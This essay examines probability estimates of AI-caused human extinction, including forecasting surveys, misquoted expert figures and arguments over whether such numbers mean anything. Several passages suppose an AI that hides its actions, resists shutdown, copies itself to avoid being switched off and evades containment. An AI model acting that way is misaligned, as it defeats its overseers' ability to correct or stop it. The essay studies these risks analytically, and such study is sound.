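# Refusing to quantify AI extinction risk versus asserting a tiny probability

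## What a probability of AI extinction is, and three ways of rejecting one

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think future systems could cause human extinction, and many of them put a percentage on the risk. Critics reject these percentages for different reasons. Some think the true figure is tiny, some think nobody can give a useful figure, and others regard the scenario as science fiction and see nothing to estimate. These positions imply different views about evidence and policy, but people often treat them as one in public debate.

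The debate reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried both posts the next morning. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger also wrote that he considers the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which he expects to arise once AI systems start improving themselves.

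Coxon's claim was an old one, as Lichtenberg noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), but this time it spread. Within days the post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, whose reporters thought Hubinger's endorsement had made the warning far more explosive. A copy of the post in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) showed 169 million. Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) that other researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Millions of people were now reading a kind of percentage that few of them had seen before.

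### Credence and frequency

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event expects it about as strongly as they would expect to draw a red ball, blindfolded, from a jar of ten red balls and ninety white ones. A person's credences must be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 10% to extinction within ten years must give 90% to humanity surviving that decade, and at least 10% to any broader event that includes extinction, such as AI killing a billion people or more.

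A measured frequency is a count of how often something has happened. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasts estimates of AI extinction risk with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a hundred years of aviation records, and with rain forecasts, which draw on physics and a long history of weather. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is nothing to count, and Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign".

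This is a fair description of where the number comes from, but it does not show that the number is worthless. People form credences about one-off events all the time, such as whether a jury will convict a particular defendant or whether a merger will go through. A sensible person forming a credence uses a frequency as evidence if one exists, and otherwise has to rely on weaker evidence and loses a way of checking the result. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days can look back and see whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can do that with human extinction, which could happen only once and would leave no one to check the forecast.

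People who give high numbers often admit that they are guessing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, who has put the risk at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The article explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Similarly, two people might both say there is a 10% chance of drawing a red ball from a jar, though one has counted the balls and the other has never seen inside. The second person should be ready to change that number a great deal after a few draws. A listener can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of estimate it is, which is one reason some philosophers prefer to represent such beliefs by a range.

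### p(doom), and what it leaves out

People informally call these credences p(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. The term began as shorthand in the rationalist community, a largely online circle interested in reasoning under uncertainty. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. AI researchers adopted it, and it became more widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton began to warn publicly about AI.

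The "doom" in p(doom) is not precisely defined. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others, as Axios noted, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom): roughly 50% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that AI will take over.

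Some figures also carry a condition. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, put his at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. To compare that with an unconditional figure one has to multiply. Leaving aside any route to extinction that does not involve superintelligence:

P(extinction in ten years) = P(superintelligence in ten years) × P(extinction in ten years, given superintelligence)

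Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence in a given period, and a 50% chance of extinction if it arrives, would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Two people who quote 50% and 10% may therefore agree, with one giving the risk if superintelligence arrives and the other giving the overall risk. Published figures range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to hundredths of a percent, partly because people are answering different questions.

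A figure therefore means little without its event and its time limit, and both tend to change as people repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, so his period runs to September 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly, but a few lines later gives the same figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also uses the earlier date, and the line beneath it puts the odds of humans still existing by then at almost 90%. The mistake probably came from Coxon, whose "end of the decade" does mean about 2030, but who gave no number. Axios printed the two posts one above the other and summarized them as a warning about "this decade". Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher in the same exchange, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years, which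 is a different event over a different period.

The size of the claim depends on the date. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years is then about 1% a year, or between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. Conversely, a 10% risk of extinction by the end of 2030 would imply a risk of about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger's actual view probably differs even more from the misquotation, since he thinks today's models pose little risk and is worried about systems that do not yet exist.

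When an interviewer at a conference in Washington in September 2025 asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a p(doom) number, he gave a probability for a different event. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not mention extinction. The two figures add up to 100%, so if they are meant literally, the 25% covers every future that falls short of going very well, and extinction is only one of these. His answer shows only that his credence in extinction is no higher than 25%, and it could be far lower.

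Others soon specified the outcome that Amodei had left vague. The same Axios article defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Windows Central wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the remark as a view on "the odds of an apocalypse". Writers had done much the same with Amodei's earlier range of 10% to 25%. The Blaze, relying on the Daily Mail, gave it as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) listed it under a definition of p(doom) as the destruction of humanity by superintelligent AI, and Shendruk includes it in a table of extinction estimates. A critic who attacks "Amodei's 25% chance of extinction" is therefore attacking an estimate that Amodei did not give on that stage.

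### Three kinds of dismissal

People who reject the high figures make at least three kinds of statement. The quotations in the next three paragraphs are invented to show each kind in its pure form.

A stated small probability is an explicit number, or a comparison with another unlikely event, that puts the risk very low. An example is "The chance that AI wipes us out this century is about one in ten thousand." Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to TechRadar's 2024 article *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Forecasting tournaments have also produced low numbers.

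A refusal to quantify is the claim that no available number is well founded enough to guide policy or, in a stronger form, that no such number means anything. The software engineer Jake Gold made roughly the weaker claim in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), published a week after Hubinger's post. Gold argued that a percentage implies expertise, and that the public and journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a fuller case against using such estimates in policy.

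A category dismissal is the claim that AI extinction is science fiction or fantasy, so there is no reason to assign it a probability. For example, someone might say, "Machines exterminating humanity is a film plot, and I don't assign probabilities to film plots."

People rarely keep these statements separate, so a listener may have to ask a few questions to find out which one a speaker is making.

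| Question | Stated small probability | Refusal to quantify | Category dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker accept that a probability exists? | Yes, and gives it | Perhaps, but nobody knows it well enough to use; in the strong form, no | The question does not arise |
| What evidence would move them? | Anything that makes the event more or less likely | A method of estimation with a good record, or a well-tested model | A demonstration that the scenario could happen in the real world |
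| Could they be shown wrong? | Hardly by the event itself; indirectly, if related forecasts fail | Yes, by a well-founded estimate, whether high or low | Only if they say in advance what would count as real |
| Does the statement count against a rival's low number? | No, it is a low number itself | Yes, as much as against a high one | Strictly yes, though many listeners hear it as "about zero" |

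The second question is often the quickest to ask. According to Axios, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could cause a catastrophe by itself. A person who says 0.01% ought to raise that figure as systems acquire these abilities, and to say roughly by how much. Someone who refuses to quantify the risk can become more worried by the same progress and still deny that anyone knows how to turn that progress into a percentage.

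A credence of exactly zero is a special case. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a credence in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) starts at zero, the right-hand side stays at zero whatever the evidence. A speaker who literally means "0%" has in effect made a category dismissal, despite giving a number, because no discovery could change the answer. Most people who say zero presumably mean "very small", but it is worth asking them whether they do.

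### Why "meaningless" and "0.01%" do not go together

If every numerical probability of AI extinction is meaningless, then 0.01% is meaningless too. Someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% on that ground cannot then rely on 0.01%, or on a word like "negligible", which also expresses a small probability. A weaker form of refusal is to say that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Someone who takes this view may privately believe that the risk is small, but cannot offer that belief as a reason for a policy. Showing that 10% lacks support does not show that the true probability is lower, because the same lack of evidence counts against 30% and 0.001%. Conversely, a critic who gives 0.01% can say that Hubinger reasoned badly, but cannot object to his giving a number at all.

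Axios reported LeCun as saying that any guess is a wild one, and also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These claims contradict each other only if "wild" means "meaningless". A person can be very unsure of two quantities and still be sure which is larger. Many people know that Lagos has more people than Reykjavik, for example, but could not give either population to the nearest hundred thousand. Being sure of the order still requires some evidence about both quantities. If "wild" means only "very uncertain", LeCun needs a reason to think that even a pessimistic figure for AI falls below an optimistic one for nuclear war, which has no measured frequency either. He has stated a small probability, and the complaint about missing data applies to him as much as to Hubinger.

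Shendruk's essay has a related problem. Shendruk mainly argues that predictions of AI extinction are meaningless because there is no data, but then remarks that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This remark argues from a reference class, the set of past events used to estimate how likely a new one is, and its natural conclusion is that the chance is low. How much weight the argument deserves is debatable, since nobody would be left to look back on a prophecy of total extinction that came true. It still gives a rough estimate, which needs the kind of evidence that Shendruk has just said nobody has.

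## Giving a very small probability

Anyone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, or one in ten million, needs some reason for thinking it is that low, and a lack of data isn't one. The better arguments start from what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone.

### Reasons to expect a low number

AI would cause human extinction only if all of the following happened. Someone would have to build AI far more capable than people. The system, or whoever directs it, would then have to act in a way that threatens human survival. The people responsible would have to miss the danger or fail to stop it, and the disaster would have to reach every community on Earth.

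LeCun expects engineers to stop the chain of events that would lead to extinction at an early step. In a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, he said that engineers will have to build superhuman AI in stages, rather than see it emerge one day. They will begin with systems less intelligent than people, which they can run in isolation and switch off. He compared the job to making jet engines safe, a long effort that succeeded. He also expects AI to lack any wish to dominate, because he thinks that wish comes from evolution in hierarchical social species. He said that baboons have this wish but orangutans, for example, do not.

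Killing everyone is also far harder than causing a disaster. The world has more than 8 billion people, so a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would leave over 800,000 alive, some on remote islands or in submarines. An AI that wanted to kill the rest would have to hunt them down or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Even an AI that can outthink people may long lack the physical means to do either.

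Another reason to give a low probability is that people may respond to warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round of a regular survey, held in May and June 2026, of a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions). The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Yet the experts' median for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was only 2%. The typical expert therefore expects a serious accident but not a global catastrophe. Some forecasters explained that early disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything that large could happen.

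LeCun told The Hub that people will stop building AI if it proves impossible to make safe. He cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s but dropped as too dangerous.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a country that gave up nuclear cars lost very little and gave no rival an advantage. The same governments kept their nuclear weapons because their rivals had them. The physicist Max Tegmark, who debated LeCun in Toronto that evening, told The Hub that AI is more like nuclear weapons. A company or an army that refuses to hand decisions to AI will lose to one that does, so each has a reason to carry on even if all of them see the danger. Warnings also help only if they come early enough, and a system clever enough to be a threat might have reason to avoid giving any.

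### A chain of probabilities

To get a number from this argument, one multiplies the chances of the steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(extinction) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2) × ...

The table below works through one such chain for the years to 2100. Only the 90% in the first row comes from real forecasters, and the other numbers are illustrations. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put the first row's question to two groups. The median answer was 90% in the group sceptical of AI risk and 88% in the group worried about it.

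| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Lower | Central | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2. At least one such system acts on aims that threaten human survival | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 3. People fail to notice and contain it in time | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 4. It causes a global catastrophe | 20% | 30% | 45% |
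| 5. The catastrophe kills everyone | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **All five steps** | **0.06%** | **0.49%** | **2.6%** |

None of the central numbers is extreme, yet the result is below half a percent. The argument's strength is that a person can take every step seriously and still end up with a small total.

However, the total is much less stable than the individual steps. Raising one of the 30% steps to 45% gives 0.73%, which hardly matters. Raising every step gives 2.6%, about forty times the 0.06% that results from lowering every step. Errors are quite likely to go in the same direction, because the same outlook affects the estimate for every step. Someone who trusts engineers to give AI the right aims will probably also trust them to notice when something goes wrong.

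The chain can also come out too low because it is easy to forget that each probability has to assume the earlier steps have already happened. By step 5, for example, the AI has already beaten every attempt to contain it and caused a global catastrophe. It is probably much more capable than a typical advanced AI, so the chance that it could kill every human is higher than the very low chance many people would give for AI in general.

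The table also covers only one route to extinction. Tegmark listed two others in the same series of interviews: a person could deliberately use a powerful AI to kill as many people as possible, or humans could gradually lose control of an economy that no longer needs them. If each of the three routes had a probability of 0.49%, and no two could happen together, the total would be about 1.5%.

Survival can also be described as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Suppose that over the century people build a hundred systems powerful enough to cause extinction, and that each one independently has a 99.9% chance of never doing so. The chance that all hundred stay safe is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a risk of about 9.5%. The dispute is over how likely each step is and how many separate chances there are for the whole chain to happen, so listing the steps does not settle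 whether the risk is low.

### Who gives low numbers, and for what

The best-known low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology estimated the probability of various threats, discussed their estimates and had incentives to write persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

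These forecasts are dated, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release. The blogger Scott Alexander also suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament and had too little time to absorb them.

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up that deals with this complaint. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met on video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population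 below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the study, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Since the organisers picked people for their disagreement, we can't infer from either median what forecasters in general believe. But the low numbers are hard to attribute to ignorance, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

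The two groups differed mostly in their general outlook and in how quickly they expected change. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents. When the researchers asked by what year AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% probability, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A sceptic's 0.12% is therefore compatible with considerable trouble after 2100, and several of the sceptics thought their own figures worryingly high.

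The study also shows how someone who gives a low probability can say in advance what would change it. One of the most informative questions was whether, by 2030, an organisation that tests AI systems would find one able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. To illustrate how much a good question of this kind can matter, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives the worrying answer a 20% chance. The sceptic would move to 3.37% after that answer and to 0.41% after the reassuring one. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average to the original 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%), as they must if the sceptic's credences are consistent.

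The institute's 2026 panel estimated the probability of a less extreme outcome than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people) within five years. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Their median for 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The overall 5% is therefore as low as it is largely because the experts expect slower progress than in the rapid case, so someone who expects rapid progress can't simply adopt it.

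In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which reports the median answer of four leading models, originally GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model runs its own web searches and writes a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On 10 September the median probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause, was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

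These medians are higher than the human experts' for 2030, 2050 and 2100, but the models' individual answers varied widely. For 2050, GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, while Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the experts' 2%. It's unclear how much independent evidence these answers add, because the models were trained on what people have written about AI risk and can look up published forecasts. The models, like superforecasters, do well on ordinary forecasting questions, but that accuracy may not carry over to events this rare.

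| Forecasters | Asked in | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | | | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | | | 3% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | | | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | | | 20% |
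| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models in AIRO | September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The figures in the last column can't be compared without the third column, because a person's figure for extinction can't be higher than their figure for the broader catastrophe. *List of p(doom) values*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, records that the tournament experts who gave 3% for extinction gave 12% for an AI catastrophe. If the same one-to-four ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 5% by 2100 would correspond to a little over 1% for extinction. This conversion is rough because the people and the year are different.

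The institute made this kind of mistake in its own announcement. It wrongly described Amodei's 25% as an estimate of the probability of human extinction, and set it beside the panel's estimates of 0.3% and 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

### LeCun and the asteroid

LeCun usually appears near the bottom of public lists of p(doom) estimates, at "below 0.01%". The PauseAI list adds that he considers AI doom less likely than an asteroid. TechRadar treated the percentage and the comparison as equivalent, but they imply very different probabilities.

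The comparison goes back at least to the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, where LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI. Von Wendt (2023), who disagreed with LeCun, paraphrased his view in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* as a risk "as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid". This estimate differs slightly from the later version, "less likely than", which gives only an upper limit.

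According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, apparently without naming a period. A 2003 expert report put the chance of a large impact at about 1 in 1 billion per year, which is roughly 1 in 10 million, or 0.00001%, over a century. Astronomers have since tracked most of the large asteroids that come near Earth, so a current figure for this century would probably be lower. The risk of extinction would be lower still, because not every large impact would kill everyone.

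The 0.01% in the lists, or one in ten thousand, is a thousand times the century figure from 2003 and ten thousand times Tegmark's. One in ten million is below 0.01%, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but most readers will take "below 0.01%" to mean something near 0.01%. The percentage may well be a compiler's rough translation of LeCun's asteroid comparison rather than a number he worked out. His more recent comparison with nuclear war sets a far looser limit than the asteroid did. By October 2026 he was giving no number, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, only that he wasn't worried "at all".

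LeCun's reasons could support a risk of 1%, and perhaps 0.1%, but it is much harder to see how they could support one in ten million. In the interview with The Hub, he called the language models of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. That bet has a year and a half left, and language models still lead the field. He had a possible design for safe AI but said nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works". An untested design has a far greater chance of failing than one in ten million. LeCun also expects people to stop if they can't make AI safe, so failure would not necessarily lead to extinction, but that prediction might be wrong too.

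### The chance that the argument is wrong

This problem is a general one, and it affects any very small estimate that rests on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The argument itself might contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster and let A mean "the argument is sound". Then:

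P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone argues that the risk of AI extinction is one in a million. You find the argument convincing and think it is 95% likely to be sound. If it turns out to be flawed, you would put the risk at 1%. Your overall credence should be:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

This is 0.05%, about 500 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Once an estimate is this small, lowering the argument's own number barely changes the total, so only the chance of a mistake is worth working on.

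Physicists faced this problem when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by at least forty zeros. The collider may be perfectly safe, but the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is vastly larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the number is almost useless for judging how safe it is.

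Mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained an error. They distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. For AI, the calculation is trivial, but the theory (for example, that intelligence brings no drive for power) and the model (for example, that extinction has to pass through five particular steps) are doubtful. Physicists can rely on theories that have survived decades of experiment, but no comparable theory exists for the behaviour of machines more intelligent than people.

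The 1% in the example is itself a guess, and the formula can't show which figure is right. Using 0.01% instead would bring the total down to about six in a million. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know these values accurately. But to keep the total anywhere near one in a million, a person who allows a 5% chance of a flaw has to think that the risk would still be below about 1 in 50,000 if the argument failed. They need a reason for this that doesn't depend on the failed argument. Without one, they can say only that the total lies somewhere between a few in a million and a few in a thousand.

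Doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-million estimate nearly always raises the estimate, because there is almost no room below it and a great deal above. This answers another reply, that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk, which is true for most estimates. For the same reason, doubt lowers estimates near certainty. TechRadar's article gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.999999%. If his argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 50%, the total falls to 97.5%.

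A second, independent argument lowers the estimate a lot. If two arguments each have an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If the risk is 1% when both fail, the total drops to about 26 in a million. But the several arguments for a low number are not fully independent. If AI turns out to be much more capable than the sceptics expect, it might overcome the difficulty of killing everyone and also leave people too little time to react.

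None of this weakens the superforecasters' estimate much. A forecaster who says 0.38% is normally giving an overall degree of belief that already makes some allowance for being wrong. Even when the number comes straight from an argument, doubt about the argument matters much less at this size. Applying the formula to the 0.49% from the chain above, again with a 95% chance that the argument is sound and a 1% risk if it isn't, gives 0.51%.

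### One percent, a tenth of a percent, one in a million

These three need very different support, though in conversation people often treat them all as ways of saying "very unlikely". The table shows two tests. The first is how unlikely each step would have to be in a chain of five equally likely steps. The second is how much credence the speaker can give to the researchers who say 10% being right. Someone who gives that a 5% chance is committed to a risk of at least 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

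| Claimed risk | Probability of each of five steps | Highest possible credence that "10%" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 1 in 100 |
| One in a million | 6% | 1 in 100,000 |

An estimate of 1% is easy to defend. Someone can think each step is almost as likely as not, take the pessimists fairly seriously, and still arrive at 1%. The 2026 expert panel's estimate is also roughly 1% when converted from catastrophe to extinction.

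Someone who gives a probability of 0.1% has to be quite confident that the pessimists are mistaken. The sceptics in the 2023 study ended with a median of 0.12%, which means that a typical sceptic gave the concerned group's 20% less than a 1% chance of being right, after eight weeks of discussion with intelligent people who believed it. Their reason was that they didn't think theoretical arguments with many steps tell us much about the future. A reader should probably judge the sceptics' figure mainly on whether that reason justifies odds of more than a hundred to one against the concerned group.

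Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has to be 99.999% sure that Hinton and everyone else who gives 10% or more is wrong, on a question where neither side has a tested theory. The arguments for a low number don't come close to justifying that much confidence. Some comparisons imply an even lower probability. In 2023 the software engineer Grady Booch likened the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. A room holds around 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and the probability that they all drift into even the same half of it is a decimal point followed by more than 10²⁵ zeros. Booch was presumably calling the idea absurd rather than giving an estimate.

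## Saying the numbers are too unreliable for policy

A critic can refuse to accept a 10% estimate of extinction risk without being able to justify an estimate of one in a million. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their essay is the fullest case against using these estimates in government policy, and later critics mostly repeat parts of it.

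They begin with an invented forecast. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, nobody would plan for it, and people would ask for the evidence. Most percentages we see come from a tested method, so we tend to trust a number more than a vague warning, even when the number is a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly places a real burden on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it must be able to explain why in terms a reasonable sceptic could accept. A forecaster whose figure is used to support such a policy therefore has to persuade the sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the figure from a theory, or asking for trust in their own judgement.

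### No past cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. The insurer always has some choice about whom to include, such as everyone in the same city or only people of the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is wider for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, used the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done that, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

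Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these cases don't help us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what people mainly disagree about.

An estimate of the risk can depend on which past cases are chosen for comparison. Someone who lists powerful new technologies will find that none has wiped out humanity and conclude that the risk is low. A commenter on the essay at AI as Normal Technology suggested looking instead at contact between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That list points to a much higher risk, and nothing in either list shows which one AI belongs on.

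Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a more radical attack on p(doom), cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that every probability for a one-off event has this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from elections and car accidents only in degree, so they need a reason to think the difference is large enough to make AI risk estimates too unreliable for policy. Their main reason is that the estimates vary so widely.

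A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers can use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that enough data of this kind outweighs whatever assumption a person started with, so two astronomers with very different first guesses should reach similar estimates.

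No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, then guessing how much the brain performs. Even if both guesses are right, they give only a date, not whether people will lose control of the AI. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, as above, still has to guess each probability, then guess again to allow for mistakes in the argument.

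### Estimates a hundred times apart

This leaves the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12% for extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these two sets of figures differ by a factor of at least 100. They also read the forecasters' explanations and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better.

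When forecasters disagree about extinction risk, one of them may still have good evidence for their estimate. But a minister who receives estimates of 12% and 0.1% needs some way to tell which forecaster that is. A wide range can still settle a decision if every figure in it supports the same choice, but that is unlikely for a measure as costly as halting AI development.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the question beforehand, and their median was in the 40% to 60% range. Some of the gap comes from the changed wording and two years of AI progress, but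 people who go to an event on AI extinction are also more likely to worry about it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such numbers mostly measure how much different groups worry about AI.

### Whether a track record can help

We often trust a forecaster's prediction even when they can't fully explain it, because their earlier predictions turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies the same trust in forecasts of AI extinction. Having predicted many elections correctly doesn't make someone more believable about aliens, since the two subjects have so little in common.

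Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a better forecasting record doesn't guarantee better estimates of very rare events, because no scoring rule penalises exaggerating their probability enough for anyone to notice. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, the first may have the better overall record by being slightly more accurate on ordinary questions, yet still exaggerate the probability of very rare events by a factor of thousands.

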